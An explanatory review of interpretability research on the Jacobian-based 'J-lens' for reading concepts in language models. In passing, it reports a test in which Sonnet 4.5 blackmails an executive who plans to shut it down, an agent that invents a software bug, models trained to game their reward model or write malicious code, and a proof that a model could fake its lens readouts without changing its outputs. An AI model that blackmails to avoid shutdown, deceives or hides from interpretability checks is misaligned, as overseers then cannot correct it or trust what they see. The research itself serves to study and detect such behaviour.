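| Remainder, with J-space coordinates clamped | 0% | 6% |

The second column of results is better evidence than the first. The clamp now holds words such as "China" fixed, while the model's answer is a different word, so the drop from 28% to 6% is not built into the method in the same way. But clamping also preserves the original concept at every layer, where it still supports the original answer. The experiment therefore shows that the remainder rarely overcomes this support, but not how much effect the remainder could have without it.

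An arithmetic example gives stronger evidence, though it is a single prompt. To work out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the model has to compute 21 and then 42. When the researchers replaced 42 with 63, the answer became 70, which is 63 + 7. When they replaced 21 with 63, it became 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. The effect of 63 depended on which step it replaced, so the later layers must have been calculating with it. Replacing "doubled" with "tripled" also gave 70, which is 21 × 3 + 7.

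Barez and colleagues consider J-lens vectors useful for intervention and say the logit lens and the tuned lens largely lack this use. On two-step questions, however, removing the logit-lens or tuned-lens direction for the intermediate step still changed Sonnet 4.5's output, about half as much as removing the J-lens direction did.

### Swaps that fail

If many circuits read the same J-lens vector, one swap should change the answers to many questions. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with four countries, four months, four animals and four number words. For each category they wrote questions about four attributes, such as a country's capital, language or continent, and applied the same swap to all four. The correct new answer ranked first in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled the swap's strength.

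Success rates varied widely between categories. Swaps worked in 42 of 48 trials for countries and in none of 48 for number words. The other 34 successes came from 96 trials on months and animals, and most were for months. When a swap failed, the model usually gave the correct answer to the original question.

Swaps tended to fail when the activation contained little of the source word's J-lens vector. This is consistent with the swap formula, which can exchange only what is already in the activation. The researchers point out that this leaves two explanations for the number words. The model may work with small numbers outside the J-space, or it may use directions for them that differ from the J-lens vectors. With only 16 source words in four categories, the correlation could also reflect some other difference between countries and numbers.

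In the arithmetic prompt, swapping the 4 or the 17 had essentially no effect, although swapping their sum had one. Swapping the 7 made the expected new answer more likely but did not make it the top choice. The lens therefore seems to miss the first addition and part of the last one.

Some failures come from the vocabulary, because a name like "Tchaikovsky" spans several tokens and swapping the vector for its first token does not replace one composer with another. The researchers' "template lens" avoids this. For each word, Claude writes passages that would naturally continue with it. The word's template is the linear discriminant that separates activations at the end of these passages from activations at the end of passages written for other words. Swapping the template for "Tchaikovsky" with the one for "Beethoven" changed the nationality the model gave for the composer of *Swan Lake* from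 Russian to German.

On single-token concepts, templates did slightly better than J-lens vectors on one set of swaps and slightly worse on another. The template formula uses no derivatives of the model, so a successful swap does not show that a direction had to come from a Jacobian.

### One vector, different tasks

A swap can also leave a task unaffected even when the concept is present. In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5 read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" across the tokens of the question. The model then answered that the passage was in French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish, and it still detected an inserted French sentence.

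Across eight passages, the language's name appeared in J-lens readouts about equally often in every task. A word can therefore appear in a readout without affecting the task. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the J-space serves reporting and flexible reasoning, while routine processing bypasses it. However, the swap covered only the question, so another possible explanation is that the model continued in Spanish by attending to the passage.

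A test on line lengths avoids this weakness because the swap covered every position. The model had to count the characters in a line, give the first letter of the count when spelled out, or continue the text with line breaks in the right places. A swap from the forties to the sixties changed the count from 46 to 65 and the letter from F to S, but the line breaks stayed where they were. Number words hardly appeared in the readout during the line-breaking task, so there was little to swap. The model must have tracked the length in some other form.

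In another test, removing a word's vector made the model more likely to say that word. The researchers wrote prompts that implied a concept, such as France, without naming it, then asked the model to name either that country or a different one. In the earlier layers of the J-space's range, ablating the "France" vector (removing the activation's component along it) had little effect on the first task but made the model about five times as likely to say "France" by mistake on the second. Ablating the vector of another concept from the same category had a smaller effect. Removing a vector that promotes a word should make the word less likely, and ablation in later layers did. The result in earlier layers suggests that the model uses the vector to keep track of what it has to avoid.

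### Removing many J-lens vectors at once

To test how much the model depends on the J-space as a whole, the researchers ablated the ten most active J-lens vectors at each position across a range of layers. They did not ablate vectors for the ten most likely next tokens, so that the ablation would not simply stop the model from saying what it was about to say. When the ablation covered the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell from near perfect to near zero. On ordinary text, the ablation changed the model's predictions much less, and the model still wrote fluently.

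The researchers then tested the ablation on 14 tasks. Even the heaviest ablation hardly affected multiple-choice exams, sentiment classification, judging whether sentences are grammatical, picking the odd one out, or finding answers in a passage. On analogies, translation, summaries, trivia questions, simple ciphers, and sonnets, the ablated Sonnet 4.5 performed well below an unaltered Haiku 4.5.

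The researchers attribute this pattern to flexible reasoning, but the form of the answer could explain much of it. Where performance held up, the model chooses from given options or copies from a text, while in the tasks where it fell, the model must produce the answer itself. The ablation spares the most likely next tokens, but this does not protect words the model will need a few tokens later. School mathematics problems are more informative because the questions stay the same while the way of answering changes. The ablation did much less harm when the model wrote out its steps than when it had to answer directly, which fits the view that the J-space holds steps the model has not written down.

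More targeted ablations can change a model's behaviour. In one test scenario, Sonnet 4.5 discovers that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. The unaltered model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. When the researchers ablated the vectors for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "simulation", the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, and the share of runs in which it wrote that it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%.

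Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies language models, offers a more mundane explanation for such results in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026). The ablation may change the model's behavior just by stopping it from writing words like "test", since what the model has already written affects what it does next. Nanda still expects some real effect, because the blackmail rate was zero even in runs where the unaltered model did not mention a test.

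A training experiment had a better control. Gurnee and colleagues fine-tuned Haiku 4.5 to reflect on ethical principles when someone interrupted it and asked. They then tested it without interruptions on tasks where an agent had invented a software bug earlier in the transcript. Its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Ablating 176 vectors for words related to ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22, while the same ablation left the original model's score at 0.25. On a second benchmark, the ablation reversed only part of the improvement and also made the original model worse.

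### By-products of training and tests on other models

On one deflationary view, these results are a predictable by-product of training a model to predict the next token. Nanda, who finds the paper persuasive, explains why we might expect them. A model that answers a two-step question in one forward pass has to store the first result somewhere. If many circuits produce and use the same concept, sharing one direction for it is efficient. Sometimes the right next step is to output the word for that concept, so training could gradually align the shared direction with the one that produces the word.

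This argument weakens the case for treating the J-space as special, but it supports the claim that J-lens vectors approximate directions the model uses. It mostly concerns the comparison with "global workspace" theory, in which the brain makes selected information available to many processes at once. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop that theory, and their colleagues see a close parallel in the Spanish swap because it changed deliberate answers but did not affect routine writing. A model that merely shares variables among its circuits could produce the same result, so the swaps do not favour their interpretation over Nanda's.

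Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia repeated several experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, using a lens computed from only 25 prompts. Swaps had a weak but positive effect on what the model reported. Interventions worked on text in several languages but failed on poetry and arithmetic, possibly because of mistakes in the replication or because the model is less capable.

The swaps seemed at first to work on the two-step questions as well, but closer inspection showed that swapping the answer was always more effective than swapping the intermediate step. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy. To find the capital of the country that makes champagne, a model might combine a general "Frenchness" with "capital city" and reach "Paris" without first identifying France. Swapping "France" would then work only because its vector overlaps with the one for "Paris". The difference in timing on the Claude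 models is evidence against this explanation for those models, but the replication provides no such evidence for Qwen.

The same group found a promising use of the lens that Anthropic's paper had not reported. Qwen has single tokens for Chinese phrases such as "what does it mean", and these appeared in the lens's readouts of ambiguous sentences. Steering against these tokens' vectors made the model less likely to recognise puns and wordplay. However, the researchers chose the prompts by hand, and ablating the vectors had little effect.

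According to the *jacobian-lens* page on Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interpretability tools, swaps easily push smaller models too far, and changing fewer layers helps.

The averaged effect of a small change also fades over later tokens. In *J-space, open models*, Elie had an AI system measure this in six open models. At most a quarter of the immediate effect reached the next token, and only 3% to 6% did at the deepest layers. In two models tested on longer texts, the effect kept shrinking with distance. These figures are averages of derivatives, so a concept can carry much further in a particular prompt, as the "lightning" experiment shows. But they suggest one reason why the researchers usually had to apply their swaps at every position.

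### Dormant pathways

A swap can also succeed through a pathway that the model does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) described this problem in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* As an illustration, let a concept $s$ be $+1$ or $-1$, and let

$$h=(s,\,0,\,s),\qquad \text{output}=2h_2+h_3 .$$

No later layer reads the first coordinate. The second is dormant, meaning that it is always zero on real inputs but changing it would change the output. The model uses the third.

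Suppose a researcher takes the component along $(1,1,0)$ from a run with $s=-1$ and inserts it into a run with $s=+1$. The activation changes from $(1,0,1)$ to $(0,-1,1)$, and the output changes from 1 to $-1$, as it would if the concept had changed, even though the third coordinate stays the same. The intervention uses information from the unread first coordinate to change the dormant second coordinate, which changes the output.

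Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and co-authors argued in a 2024 reply that this definition of an illusion also covers sound explanations, and that the illusions found in practice came from how Makelov and co-authors had trained and evaluated their directions. Those directions came from a search for whatever made the intervention succeed. J-lens vectors don't come from such a search, which removes one source of the problem.

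An intervention along a J-lens direction can still act through a dormant coordinate. In the example, the derivative of the output is $(0,2,1)$, which correctly gives no weight to the unread coordinate but gives the most weight to the dormant one. Exchanging the component along this direction changes the activation from $(1,0,1)$ to $(1,-0.8,0.6)$. The output again changes from 1 to $-1$, and 80% of the change passes through the dormant coordinate. Ablating the component gives $(1,-0.4,0.8)$, which also moves the dormant coordinate away from zero, where it should be.

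Clamping can't separate the two routes either. It holds the combined reading $2h_2+h_3$ fixed, and so blocks both of them at once. Three other results from Gurnee and colleagues provide better evidence:

- Country swaps gave the right capital, language and continent. A dormant pathway could produce this only if it led into the circuits that normally retrieve those facts.
- In the arithmetic problem, the researchers also replaced 21 and 42 using differences between average activations from real prompts. In the example, such a difference would be $(-2,0,-2)$, which leaves the dormant coordinate alone. These replacements worked at the same layers where the J-lens showed each number, although they did not test the J-lens vectors themselves.
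- The researchers used the model's weights to find the 1% of attention heads that best copy J-lens vectors from one position to another. Switching these heads off reduced the rate at which the model reported an injected concept from 54% to 9%, while switching off random heads in the same layers did not reduce it. On ordinary documents, it also removed about a third of the words from the J-lens readout at the most affected layers, compared with 14% for random heads. The injected concepts therefore travelled along a route that is active in normal use.

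These results make it unlikely that the swaps work only through dormant pathways. They do not show how much of any swap's effect comes from the component the model normally uses, and in the example that share was only 20%.

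## How derivatives depend on activations the model never produces

In the earlier cubic example, the activation $h$ was always $+1$ or $-1$, and the remaining layers computed $h^3$, which has a derivative of 3 at both points. If those layers computed $h$ instead, the network would always give the same output, but the derivative would be 1. The derivatives differ because they also depend on the output at nearby values, such as 1.01, that the activation never takes. The derivative could be any number, since for any $c$, the function $h+c(h^3-h)$ agrees with $h$ at both points and has a derivative of $1+2c$ there.

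A regression on the data gives a slope of 1 for all these functions. Probes, differences of means, tuned lenses and sparse autoencoders also come out the same for all the networks, because researchers fit them only to activations that occur and, for the tuned lens, to the outputs that follow. An averaged Jacobian differs between the networks, so it depends on more than their behaviour on real inputs.

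### The activation manifold

The activations a model produces on real text fill only a small part of the activation space. Researchers often picture this part as a thin, curved surface called the activation manifold. At any point on the surface, the tangent directions run along it and the normal directions are perpendicular to it. If a model stores the days of the week on a circle, a step along the circle leads from one day toward the next, while a step outward from the circle leads to an activation that no day produces.

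The surface is an idealisation. With a finite vocabulary, texts up to a given length can produce only finitely many activations. These are isolated points, like $+1$ and $-1$, so they have no tangent directions. Treating them as a surface is useful when they lie close enough together to behave like one.

Let $P_T$ and $P_N$ be the projections onto the tangent and normal directions at an activation. The Jacobian there splits into two parts:

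$$J = JP_T + JP_N .$$

The outputs on the surface determine only the first part, which describes how the output changes from one activation on the surface to the next. In the earlier example, where $h=(s,0,s)$ and the output is $2h_2+h_3$, the dormant coordinate $h_2$ is a normal direction. Because $h_2$ is always 0, replacing the 2 with any other number would leave every real output unchanged.

### Same outputs, different lens

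In *How to track your tangent space*, Wyatt Mackey and colleagues prove how much freedom this leaves in the J-lens. Let $M$ be the activation manifold and let $f$ map an activation to the final vector. The theorem requires $f$ to be smooth with an integrable derivative. $M$ must have fewer dimensions than the space around it and be properly embedded, which roughly means that it is a smooth surface that includes its own limit points. Let $K$ be the set of vectors that are tangent to $M$ at almost every activation. Then for any matrix $B$ with $Bv=0$ for every $v$ in $K$, there is another smooth function $g$ such that

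$$g(h)=f(h)\ \text{ for every } h \text{ in } M,\qquad \mathbb{E}[J_g]=\mathbb{E}[J_f]+B .$$

If $K$ contains only the zero vector, $B$ can be any matrix, so the same outputs are compatible with any averaged Jacobian whatsoever.

For example, suppose activations are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1 and a token's score is $h_1$. The average derivative of the score is $(1,0)$. Now change the score to

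$$h_1+(h_1^2+h_2^2-1)(h_2-h_1).$$

The first bracket is zero everywhere on the circle, so every activation the model produces gets the same score as before. But the average derivative is now $(0,1)$, so the token's J-lens vector has turned by 90 degrees and picks out the other coordinate. The tangent part of the average is still $(\tfrac12,0)$, and only the normal part has changed.

No direction is tangent to a circle at every point, so any part of the lens can change. If all activations instead lay on a straight line through the origin, the direction of that line would belong to $K$. The lens could still change in other directions, but its readout of every real activation would stay the same.

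The proof extends a result from *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020), which showed that a classifier's outputs on its data do not determine the part of its gradients perpendicular to the data manifold.

Anyone with a network's weights can compute the derivatives, so neither theorem makes the J-lens ambiguous for a given network. But two networks with identical behaviour can have different lenses, so observing a network's outputs cannot confirm what its lens shows. The theorem guarantees only that a suitable smooth function exists, not that a transformer of a given size can compute it. However, Mackey and colleagues did change a J-lens readout of LLaMA-3.2 3B while keeping the model's outputs nearly the same. They warn that a misaligned model could in principle avoid detection this way.

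### Splitting the J-lens in two

One possible remedy is to keep only the tangent part, $\mathbb{E}[JP_T]$, which the outputs do determine. Mackey and colleagues expected this part to carry most of the useful signal and tested it on Qwen-2.5 7B, OLMo-2 7B and LLaMA-3.2 3B.

They first estimated the tangent directions at each activation. For the current token and the 15 before it, they found the 128 tokens with the most similar input vectors. They then used the derivatives of the earlier layers to calculate how the activation would move if the input vectors moved toward those neighbours. They computed a full J-lens and its two parts from 2,000 Wikipedia sequences, then tested all three on 371 prompts. The prompts came from the same six tasks they used to compare exact and averaged Jacobians. The table gives the target word's median rank, and lower is better.

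| Model | Full J-lens | Tangent part | Normal part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 24 | 84 | 46 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 14 | 125 | 13 |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B | 5 | 34 | 6 |

The tangent part alone did much worse than the full lens on all three models, while the normal part did about as well as the full lens on OLMo and LLaMA. The results varied by task. The tangent part improved the median rank on Qwen from 35 to 7 on the 25 arithmetic prompts, but it worsened the rank on OLMo from 3 to 964 for the corrected spelling of a typo.

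A second experiment seems to contradict the first. The researchers kept the lens whole and split the activation into tangent and normal parts. On LLaMA, the median rank, averaged over the six tasks, was 24 for the whole activation, 19 for its tangent part and 279 for its normal part. So the readable content of an activation lies mostly along its own tangent directions, even though the lens depends heavily on normal derivatives.

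The two results are compatible because a direction can be tangent at one activation and normal at another. Suppose activations vary along a "soccer" direction only in texts about sport. Most positions in a general corpus come from other texts, where that direction is normal, so the lens would estimate the effect of "soccer" mostly from positions where the concept is absent. The derivatives at those positions describe what would happen if a little "soccer" were added to an activation from a text about cooking, and the model may never produce the resulting activation.

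### Why the tangent part shrinks in the average

Mackey and colleagues trace the poor performance of the tangent part to cancellation. They measure this with coherence, which is the squared size of the averaged matrix divided by the average squared size of the individual matrices. Coherence is 1 if all the matrices are the same and 0 if they cancel completely. The tangent part's coherence was 88% of the full Jacobian's at layer 12 of Qwen, but 13% at layer 24 of both Qwen and LLaMA. The lens found most of the target words in layer 20 or later, where the tangent part was much less coherent than the full Jacobian in these two models.

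Low coherence doesn't require effects with opposite signs. Suppose the Jacobian is the identity in two contexts, but the tangent direction is $(1,0)$ in one and $(0,1)$ in the other. The tangent parts and their average are

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&0\\0&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}.$$

The tangent part's coherence is one half, compared with 1 for the full Jacobian, even though the network treats both contexts identically. More generally, if the tangent directions at different activations were unrelated to one another and to the Jacobians, the tangent part's relative coherence would equal the share of dimensions that are tangent. At layer 24 that share was about 9% in Qwen and 8% in LLaMA, not far below the measured 13%. The shrinkage in those layers could therefore come mostly from tangent directions changing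 between activations.

Cancellation is a less convincing explanation for OLMo. Its tangent part kept 44% of the full Jacobian's coherence at layer 28, much more than in the other two models at a similar depth, yet its median rank worsened the most. The estimated tangent directions may be wrong, and some of what counts as normal in OLMo may really be tangent. The researchers' method recovered the right directions in a small network whose structure they knew, but on OLMo its directions hardly overlapped with those from a second method, which uses neighbouring activations at the same layer.

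The amount of text also matters, because an average that shrinks this much is more vulnerable to sampling error. The researchers found that the tangent part on Qwen was still improving noticeably as they added sequences, and they suggest that a larger corpus might solve some of the problem.

Which directions count as perpendicular depends on the choice of inner product, and so does the relation between reading and writing directions. The researchers tried four inner products on LLaMA. The average of the six median ranks was 21 for the full lens and between 93 and 266 for the tangent part alone, so dropping the normal part made the lens worse with all four. The normal part alone averaged between 23 and 136. With an inner product that measures each direction by its average effect on the model's output, neither part worked well alone. The experiments are therefore better evidence that the lens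 needs its normal part than that the signal lies only in that part.

### Is this a flaw in the lens?

Given these results, J-lens directions are less closely tied to a model's behaviour than probe or autoencoder directions. *Credit Assignment via Neural Manifold Noise Correlation* (2026), a paper on estimating a network's derivatives by adding noise to its activations, explains why this might matter. The later layers train only on activations that occur, so their response to a change at right angles to those activations is "essentially undefined" and reflects the random weights from which training began.

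*Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) examines how small changes to a network's initial weights affect its final weights. Along many directions, training left these changes nearly intact. They had virtually no effect on outputs for inputs like the training data, but did affect outputs for very different inputs. The experiment changed weights, not activations, so it supports the concern only indirectly.

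But any causal claim about a model concerns something that did not happen. If a model answered "8" because it had represented "spider", then it would have answered differently had it represented something else on the same prompt. Without considering activations that did not occur on that prompt, we can describe correlations but can't say what the activation caused. A derivative at least measures how the actual network responds, and in the steering tests on 19 models it predicted the side effects of real interventions fairly well.

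Training also partly constrains how the network responds to unfamiliar activations. Mackey and colleagues do not expect the normal part to be arbitrary in practice, because a network has limited capacity and training tends to favour simple functions. If it were arbitrary, it could hardly have found the target words on OLMo and LLaMA as well as it did. *Credit Assignment via Neural Manifold Noise Correlation* also reports that the Jacobian comes to align with the activations during training, so that a fairly small number of principal components account for much of it.

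The two papers define "normal" differently, which makes that alignment easier to reconcile with a useful normal part. In the noise study, a direction is normal only if it lies outside the space spanned by all the activations. Mackey and colleagues call a direction normal if it leaves the surface at one particular activation. The "soccer" direction would be normal by their definition in a text about cooking, but other texts still train the later layers to respond to it. The network's response to "soccer" in the cooking text is then an extrapolation from those texts, not a leftover from its random starting weights.

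How much the dependence on unseen activations matters depends on the claim. It doesn't weaken a claim about how a model would respond if someone added a vector. It is a stronger objection to the claim that the model uses the vector in normal operation, because a dormant pathway can have a large derivative even though it carries no signal. Interventions that stay on the manifold of activations the model normally produces give better evidence that it uses the vector. Mackey and colleagues cite work by Wurgaft and co-authors in which steering along the manifold moved a model smoothly between choices, while steering off it could destroy the model's fluency.

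The objection is strongest when someone may have trained the model to produce misleading readouts. Training can also make probes fail, as it did with the reward-hacking probe, but that training changed the model's activations. Under the theorem, the lens can change while every activation and output stays the same.

### Testing gradients on randomised weights

The worry that an explanation might not reflect what a network learned is older than the J-lens. Researchers studying image classifiers used gradients to draw saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a classification. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests for these maps. One test replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working back layer by layer. The other trains a network on randomly shuffled labels until it has memorised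 them. If a map reflects what the network learned, it should change in both cases.

Plain gradients passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero at each ReLU during the backward pass, failed. Its maps hardly changed even when all the weights were random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model.

When several blocks of the network had random weights, methods that multiply the gradient by the input still produced images in which a viewer could make out the bird from the original photograph, because its shape came from the input. The signs of the values, however, no longer matched those from the trained network. A J-lens readout is also a product, in this case of an averaged Jacobian and an activation. The autoencoder experiments on random transformers showed that activations can carry information about the input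 even in a random network. A plausible readout is therefore not enough to show that the lens reflects what the model learned.

Two papers from 2021 complicated the results. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* found that the outcome depends on the task. It used images with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained separate networks to classify each. Guided backpropagation passed on this task because it highlighted the object that determined the label and gave visibly different maps for a random network. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* found that methods that leave gradients unmodified are sensitive to randomised weights, but that the result depends on how the weights are randomised. It suggests that random weights may make the network's function less smooth and its gradients noisier, so a method could pass simply because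 its map became noisier.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) extends the argument to probes, autoencoders and causal methods. The title refers to a brain-imaging study in which standard statistics found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead fish. The paper recommends comparing every finding with the same method's result on a system that lacks the supposed mechanism, such as a network with random weights, a randomly rotated set of activations or a partly trained model. It calls this test "a low bar" because a method can pass it while several incompatible explanations still fit the model equally well.

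The theorem about the J-lens concerns networks that have the same outputs but different derivatives. Randomising the weights does not test for this problem, because it changes the outputs as well as the derivatives. Plain gradients pass the randomisation tests, even though the theorem of Anders and colleagues applies to them in full.

### J-lenses during training

At least one person has computed the J-lens on an untrained language model. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training*, an individual's model page, covers 24 training checkpoints, with lenses computed from 25 documents. At layer 20 of each checkpoint, the author multiplied the transposed Jacobian by the same 32 random vectors and compared the results.

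The untrained model's results had an average cosine similarity of 0.509 with those of the fully trained one. The residual stream contributes an identity matrix to the Jacobian, so for each random vector $v$, both models' results contain $v$ whatever their weights are. After the author subtracted $v$, the similarity fell to 0.008, whereas two separate samples of 25 documents from the same checkpoint gave a similarity of 0.987. Apart from the identity matrix, then, the J-lens of this model at this layer comes almost entirely from training.

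That is a good result for the lens, but plain gradients achieved the same kind of result on images. It shows that the matrix depends on the trained weights, but it doesn't show that the words in the lens's readouts are right. The page provides word readouts only for the final model, so it doesn't show whether an untrained model's lens would also produce plausible words. A useful comparison would keep the trained unembedding matrix, so that the readout could still produce meaningful words, and randomise the other layers, as one version of the autoencoder experiments did.

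Other comparisons start from models that have finished pretraining. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues compared a base model with its post-trained version, which developers had trained further to act as an assistant. Reactions such as empathy or safety concerns appeared in the readout while the model was still reading the user's message, but only in the post-trained version. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* instead used the base model's lens for every later version. With a fixed lens, any difference in the readouts before the model's own final steps must come from the activations, but the lens cannot reflect changes in how the later layers respond to those activations.

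## Trained and computed lenses compared on the same tests

Randomising a network's weights can show that a lens depends on what the network learned, but not that the words in its readouts are right. To check the words, researchers use prompts that require the model to work out a known concept without writing it down. A good lens should rank the word for that concept near the top at some layer. The J-lens does better than the logit lens and the tuned lens on this test, but worse than both on an older test of how well a lens predicts the model's next token.

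### Prompts with an unspoken step

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced six sets of such prompts, and other groups have since used the same sets or close imitations. The first five examples below come from *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers*, a post about a modified J-lens.

| Set | Example | Unspoken concept |
|---|---|---|
| Multihop | "the color of the planet fourth from the Sun is" | Mars |
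| Multilingual | "lo opuesto de 'grande' es" (the opposite of "big" is) | small |
| Association | A woman can't shop without strangers pointing and holding up phones | fame |
| Typo | "our favorite resturant" | restaurant |
| Poetry | The first line of a couplet, about a wagging tail, ending in "fog" | dog |
| Order of operations | (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 | 21 |

Gurnee and colleagues chose concepts that fit in one token and that neither appear in the prompt nor are the model's next output. They read each prompt at a single position and counted a concept as recovered at $k$ if the lens ranked its word in the top $k$ at any layer. They plotted the share of concepts recovered against the logarithm of $k$ and took the area under the curve, scaled so that a lens that always ranks the concept first scores 1.

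If $k$ runs from 1 to 1,000, a word whose best rank is $r$ contributes $1-\log r/\log 1000$. That is 1 for first place, 0.67 for tenth and 0.33 for hundredth, so moving from tenth place to first counts as much as moving from thousandth to hundredth.

Other groups score similar prompts differently. The R-lens post checks whether the word is in the top ten at each layer and averages over layers. Yan and colleagues count every combination of layer and position at which the word is in the top ten. These choices can change which lens wins. Suppose a model has 60 layers, and we read it at one position with two lenses:

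| | Area under the curve | Average over layers | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lens A: first place at one layer, nowhere else | 1.00 | 0.02 | 1 |
| Lens B: tenth place at 20 layers | 0.67 | 0.33 | 20 |

Lens A gives the clearer sign that the concept is present at all, while lens B is better for following it through the network.

mischief (2026), in *the logit lens zoo*, a guide to the many variants of the logit lens, also points readers to WorkspaceBench, a benchmark for lenses meant to read a model's "global workspace", and recommends its discussion of what such a lens ought to do.

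### The ranking reverses with the test

In the comparison by Gurnee and colleagues, the J-lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on multihop and association and substantial on the other four. The tuned lens came last, and on association and poetry it recovered almost nothing. In those two sets, the token that follows the tested position is a full stop or a line break. Because the tuned lens is trained to match the model's output, it is likely to show punctuation there rather than "fame" or "dog".

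Gurnee and colleagues also scored the lenses on the tuned lens's training objective, agreement with the model's next-token prediction. The tuned lens was best at every layer, and the J-lens was worst, behind even the logit lens through most of the network. They regard the J-lens's low score as "a feature rather than a defect", which is fair for a tool meant to show intermediate steps. But the tuned lens and the J-lens each did best on the test closest to its purpose, so neither ranking shows which is better in general. Interventions are a more neutral test, and the J-lens's directions also had larger effects there than those of the other two lenses.

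The researchers call the logit lens "a very useful tool" that finds much of the same content in the layers where it works. In their experience, the tuned lens has added nothing useful to the other two lenses.

The lenses' agreement with one another varied by layer. In roughly the first third of the network, no two lenses agreed on the top word. Between about 38% and 58% of the way through, the average cosine similarity between the J-lens and logit lens vectors rose from near zero to about 0.7, but their top words still rarely matched. This can happen because a vector of length one that has a cosine of 0.7 with another has a perpendicular component of length 0.71, slightly longer than its component along the other vector. After about 62%, the two lenses' readouts converged, and in the last few layers all three lenses showed the model's next token.

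The J-lens's advantage over the logit lens is therefore mostly in the middle layers, and computing a Jacobian adds little when reading only the last layers.

The six sets contain ordinary puzzles, but the people most interested in lenses often want to know whether a model has a hidden objective. Petrowitsch and colleagues report that Gurnee and colleagues applied the J-lens to two models trained to misbehave. One had learned to exploit biases in its reward model, the system that grades answers during training, and its readout included "reward" and "bias". The other tended to write malicious code, and its readout included "secretly" and "trick".

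These readouts came from models already known to misbehave, on prompts that brought out the behaviour. They show that a hidden objective can leave readable words in a model's activations. It is less clear whether an auditor who didn't know what to look for would have found the right prompts or picked those words out of the lists.

### Keeping only the largest Jacobians

Yan and colleagues' variant of the J-lens averages Jacobians over only the pairs of positions where they are largest. They compared several cut-offs on Qwen3-8B using the six sets of prompts, and computed every version of the lens from the same 200 texts.

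| Pairs of positions kept | Average count of layers and positions showing the concept |
|---|---|
| All | 18.71 |
| Largest 50% | 18.60 |
| Largest 20% | 22.14 |
| Largest 10% | 22.00 |
| Largest 1% | 16.45 |
| Only each position's effect on itself | 17.07 |
| Only effects on later positions | 15.02 |

The paper's "recall rate" is a count, not a percentage. Keeping the largest 20% of pairs raised the count by 18%. The gain was about a third on association, typos and order of operations, a fifth on multilingual prompts and 8% on poetry. On multihop, the count fell from 16.58 to 16.35. The table gives no margins of error, and the best cut-off was known only after the test, so a new model might need a different one.

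Yan and colleagues explain the gain by treating the small Jacobians as noise. Other researchers have worried more about extreme positions. Petrowitsch and colleagues report that the reference J-lens code skips the first 16 positions of each prompt because they act as attention sinks, which draw a lot of attention whatever the text contains. A filter that keeps the largest Jacobians could favour such positions unless the code skips them first.

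In the last two rows of the table, a lens computed only from each position's effect on itself kept 91% of the full lens's count, and one computed only from effects on later positions kept 80%. The two kinds of effect evidently carry much of the same information. Yan and colleagues had tried to separate the lens's ability to predict the next token from its ability to find unspoken concepts, but both abilities declined when they removed each position's effect on itself.

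### Changing the backward pass

Barez and colleagues note that J-lens readouts are most informative from about 38% to 92% of the way through the layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that earlier ones are noisy. Early activations may contain nothing that a word could describe, or the lens may lose their content because errors build up as the derivatives pass back through many layers. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* argues for the second explanation.

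The R-lens uses the same averaging as the J-lens but changes how backpropagation passes through some steps of the network. It borrows the changes from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method for dividing up a network's output among its inputs:

- In each normalisation step on the residual stream, it treats the divisor as a constant.
- In each MLP, it treats the nonlinear factor of the activation function as a constant, as Golden's detached Jacobian does.
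- Where an MLP multiplies two numbers together, it halves the derivative with respect to each.

Halving the derivatives prevents double counting. Suppose the two numbers are 3 and 2, so their product is 6. The ordinary derivative of the product with respect to each number is the other number. Multiplying each number by its derivative and adding the results gives 3 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 12, twice the product. With halved derivatives, the sum is 6.

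The R-lens needs no labels and minimises no loss, so it is as much a computed lens as the J-lens, though it adds choices. In some models one MLP is always active alongside others that the model switches on and off, and the researchers tried multiplying the always-active MLP's output by several different constants. Like the detached Jacobian, its matrix no longer contains true derivatives, so the R-lens's vectors don't strictly measure the average effect of a small change.

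The post compares the two lenses on five sets of prompts, leaving out arithmetic. For multihop and multilingual prompts, the researchers kept only questions the model could answer. The R-lens had no advantage on the smallest ordinary model or on the smallest mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its MLPs for each token. It recovered more concepts on every other model, with the widest gap on the 284-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V4-Flash. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* provides matched pairs of the two lenses for eight models, so others can repeat the comparison.

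In one example, a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, the R-lens showed "Japan" on the token "sushi" at layer 2, and the J-lens showed it at layer 14. In another, the R-lens ranked "against" first at layer 4 on the misspelling "aganst", while the J-lens never showed it at that position. In early layers, the J-lens often gave what the post calls "trash tokens", such as rows of asterisks, and the R-lens gave far fewer.

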